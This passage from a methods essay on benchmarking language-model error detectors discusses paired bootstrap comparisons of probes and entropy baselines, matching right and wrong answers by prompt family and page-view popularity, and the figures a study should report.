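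Mishra and colleagues' probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.727. To compare the two, they drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of the 135 families and scored both detectors on each sample. The probe's lead was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141, so it may be no better than the entropy classifier, which needs less compute. If the lead stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero only with about 1,400 such families.

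Scoring both detectors on the same samples is good practice because it removes the luck that they share. Miller's formula shows how much this can help. If two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. (Miller's own worked example puts the reduction at one third, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

Even the interval from −0.074 to +0.141 may be too narrow. Mishra and colleagues chose the best of 28 layers without adjusting for that choice. They also found that 71% of the 135 families fell into 34 clusters with similar templates, so the families aren't fully independent. Resampling whole clusters would account for this dependence, just as resampling whole prompt families would in the hypothetical benchmark.

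A later test shows what can happen without matching. Mishra and colleagues applied an already trained probe to 15 new problems of two types:

| Type of irrelevant change | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distracting value in the same units as the answer | 2 | 3 | 0.667 |
| The same quantity in equivalent units | 8 | 2 | 0.688 |
| Both types pooled | 10 | 5 | 0.820 |

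Ranking the problems by type alone gives an AUROC of 0.70. The published values imply that the probe correctly ranked 26 of the 28 pairs across types, but only 15 of the 22 pairs within a type. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled score is inflated. Matching on type would have removed the advantage from type but left only eight problems.

### What matching costs

A matched set is specific to one model. In the main physics data, Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 70 of 140 problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 32, and only 25 problems were sensitive for both. The set therefore has equal numbers of both labels for Qwen, but only 23% of it is sensitive for Llama. The same applies to right and wrong answers on a closed-book benchmark, so the researcher has to match again for each new model or version, and detectors for different models are tested on different questions.

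Matching also discards most of the facts in the families where the model's accuracy is highest or lowest. A family at 95% accuracy would lose as many facts as one at 5%, and a family at 0% or 100% would disappear. In the hypothetical benchmark, the families at 40%, 50% and 60% supply 57% of the matched facts, up from 30% of the original ones. Averaging the families' scores with equal weight corrects this imbalance, but families with very little data then count as much as the rest. For a family with 10 right and 10 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has an interval of about ±0.23.

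The researcher can recover some of the loss by matching only the training data. The AUROC within each test family does not depend on the base rate, so the test set can keep all its wrong answers. For one of the hardest families, testing on all 190 wrong answers would narrow the interval to below ±0.20. The 10 right answers would still be the main limit on precision.

Finally, a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers misrepresents how useful a detector's warnings would be. If a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, 70% of its warnings are correct on the matched set, but 87.5% are correct at the natural rate of 75% wrong answers. The AUROC within a family doesn't change with the ratio, apart from sampling error, but any figure that uses a cut-off should be calculated at the natural rate.

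### Matching on page views

Matching by family leaves popularity as a shortcut within each family. Cheang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B answered 5% of prompts correctly in the lowest of three popularity groups and 52% in the highest. With equal numbers of prompts from those two groups, predicting correctness from the group alone would give an AUROC of 0.79.

A researcher can control for this with monthly page views, the measure of popularity in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA. Suppose the subjects in one of the families at 20% accuracy divide at 10,000 views a month:

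| Monthly views | Right | Wrong | Kept when matching by family only | Kept when also matching by views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 30 | 30 | 30 right, about 7 or 8 wrong | 30 right, 30 wrong |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 10 | 130 | 10 right, about 32 or 33 wrong | 10 right, 10 wrong |

Matching by family alone keeps 80 facts, but a detector that uses only whether a subject has more or fewer than 10,000 views still has an AUROC of about 0.78. Matching by views as well lowers the AUROC to 0.50 and still keeps 80 facts, because each group has enough wrong answers.

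The easiest family, at 60% accuracy, would lose more facts. If its popular half has 85 right and 15 wrong answers and its obscure half has 35 right and 65 wrong, matching by views leaves 30 + 70 = 100 facts instead of 160.

Two groups are too coarse for a real benchmark, since a subject with a million views would count the same as one with 10,000. A better method is to pair each right answer with a wrong answer from the same family whose subject has a similar number of views on a log scale, for example within a factor of two. The researcher drops facts without a partner and checks that popularity alone gives an AUROC near 0.50 in every family. A single threshold, like the 1,000 views that Saynova and colleagues used to identify facts a model had probably memorised, doesn't control for differences above it.

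*When Not to Trust Language Models* also standardizes each subject's log views within its relation. This would help in building one popularity baseline for all families, but the researcher doesn't need it for matching because it doesn't change the order of subjects within a family. PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions on 16 relations are enough to start from, but it has only one template per relation, so the researcher would have to write two more.

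Popularity matters more for some relations than for others. The same study found that accuracy generally rose with page views for questions about film directors but showed no trend for questions about which country a place is in. The models did well on those questions even for obscure places, probably by guessing from the name. Matching on popularity would gain little for the country questions and could still require discarding some facts.

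Page views are only a rough guide to what was in a model's training data. They change over time, so the researcher should fix the period in advance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a period that ended before its evaluation and averages page views with page length and the number of external links. Different measures of popularity can give conflicting results. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that ESPN and Dell Technologies had many links in a network of facts but appeared only once in its sample of Wikipedia text. The answer's popularity may matter as well as the subject's, since *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a preference for popular answers in multiple-choice questions.

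Matching on popularity also raises the share of wrong answers that are about popular subjects, and these include more of the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues' detectors struggled with. A lower score after matching could therefore reflect harder errors as well as the loss of a shortcut. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) offers some evidence against the harder-errors explanation, because it found that popularity did not explain which errors on PopQA were hard to detect (AUROC 0.41).

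### The numbers to report

A reader needs at least these figures to interpret a detector's score on such a benchmark:

- The number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals in each family, before and after matching, with the grading rule and its rate of agreement with a second grader.
- The AUROC from family identity alone (0.77 before matching and 0.50 after, in the example), from popularity alone, and from the strongest of several prompt baselines like ConfabQA's, trained on the same split.
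- The detector's AUROC in each test family, the average of those values, and the pooled AUROC.
- The detector's lead over the strongest baseline, with a 95% interval from a paired comparison, the unit of resampling, and the number of families and facts. Software such as *evalci* (2026) is designed for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.
- The number of facts, subjects, templates and families that occur in both the training and the test data.
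- The number of layers and settings the researcher tried, and which data determined the choice.
- The model's natural error rate, and the share of the detector's warnings that would be correct at that rate.
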